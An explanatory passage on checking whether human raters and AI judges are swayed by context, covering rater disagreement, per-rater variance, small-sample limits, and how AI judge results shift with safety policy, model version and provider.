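When one human rater's results differ from the others', the raters may be interpreting the criterion differently. Some of Chen and colleagues' edits added a short explanation, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator said that such edits changed how much the sentence claimed in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never said so. The instructions hadn't covered this point, and either reading is defensible. This annotator had agreed with the others 88% of the time in the main batch, so the problem wasn't apparent from a general agreement score. If one rater in three reads "contradicts itself" in an unusual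 way, the group's average will show a moderate leak even though no individual rater does, and the remedy is a clearer definition rather than retraining everyone.

It is best to report how much the leak varies between raters as well as its average, and a mixed model can estimate both. Judging a single person is much harder. If a rater sees 20 swapped answers and the swap raises their flag rate from 3% to 11%, the expected number of flags rises from 0.6 to 2.2, too small a difference to act on. Answers with planted contradictions give more information per item. At invented rates of 70% and 45%, a rater would flag 14 of 20 in one context and 9 of 20 in the other, but even that gap could be chance for one person. AI judges can each rate hundreds of items in both contexts, so a team has no reason to rely on an average across judges.

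A pass also covers only the contexts that the team tried. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a different safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of their four main judges, at 1.1%, to the most affected, at 6.1%. They advise reporting results for the policy that the judge will use. A model's name may not identify the judge either. Chen and colleagues point out that different providers can run the same model at different numerical precisions, so they used a fixed provider for each judge and discarded answers from any other.

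A useful report of a pass names the raters, the criteria and the contexts. For an AI judge, it also names the model version, the provider and the instructions. If a team tests its raters with unrelated prompts and then adds the chatbot's name to the form, it needs a new test for the name.
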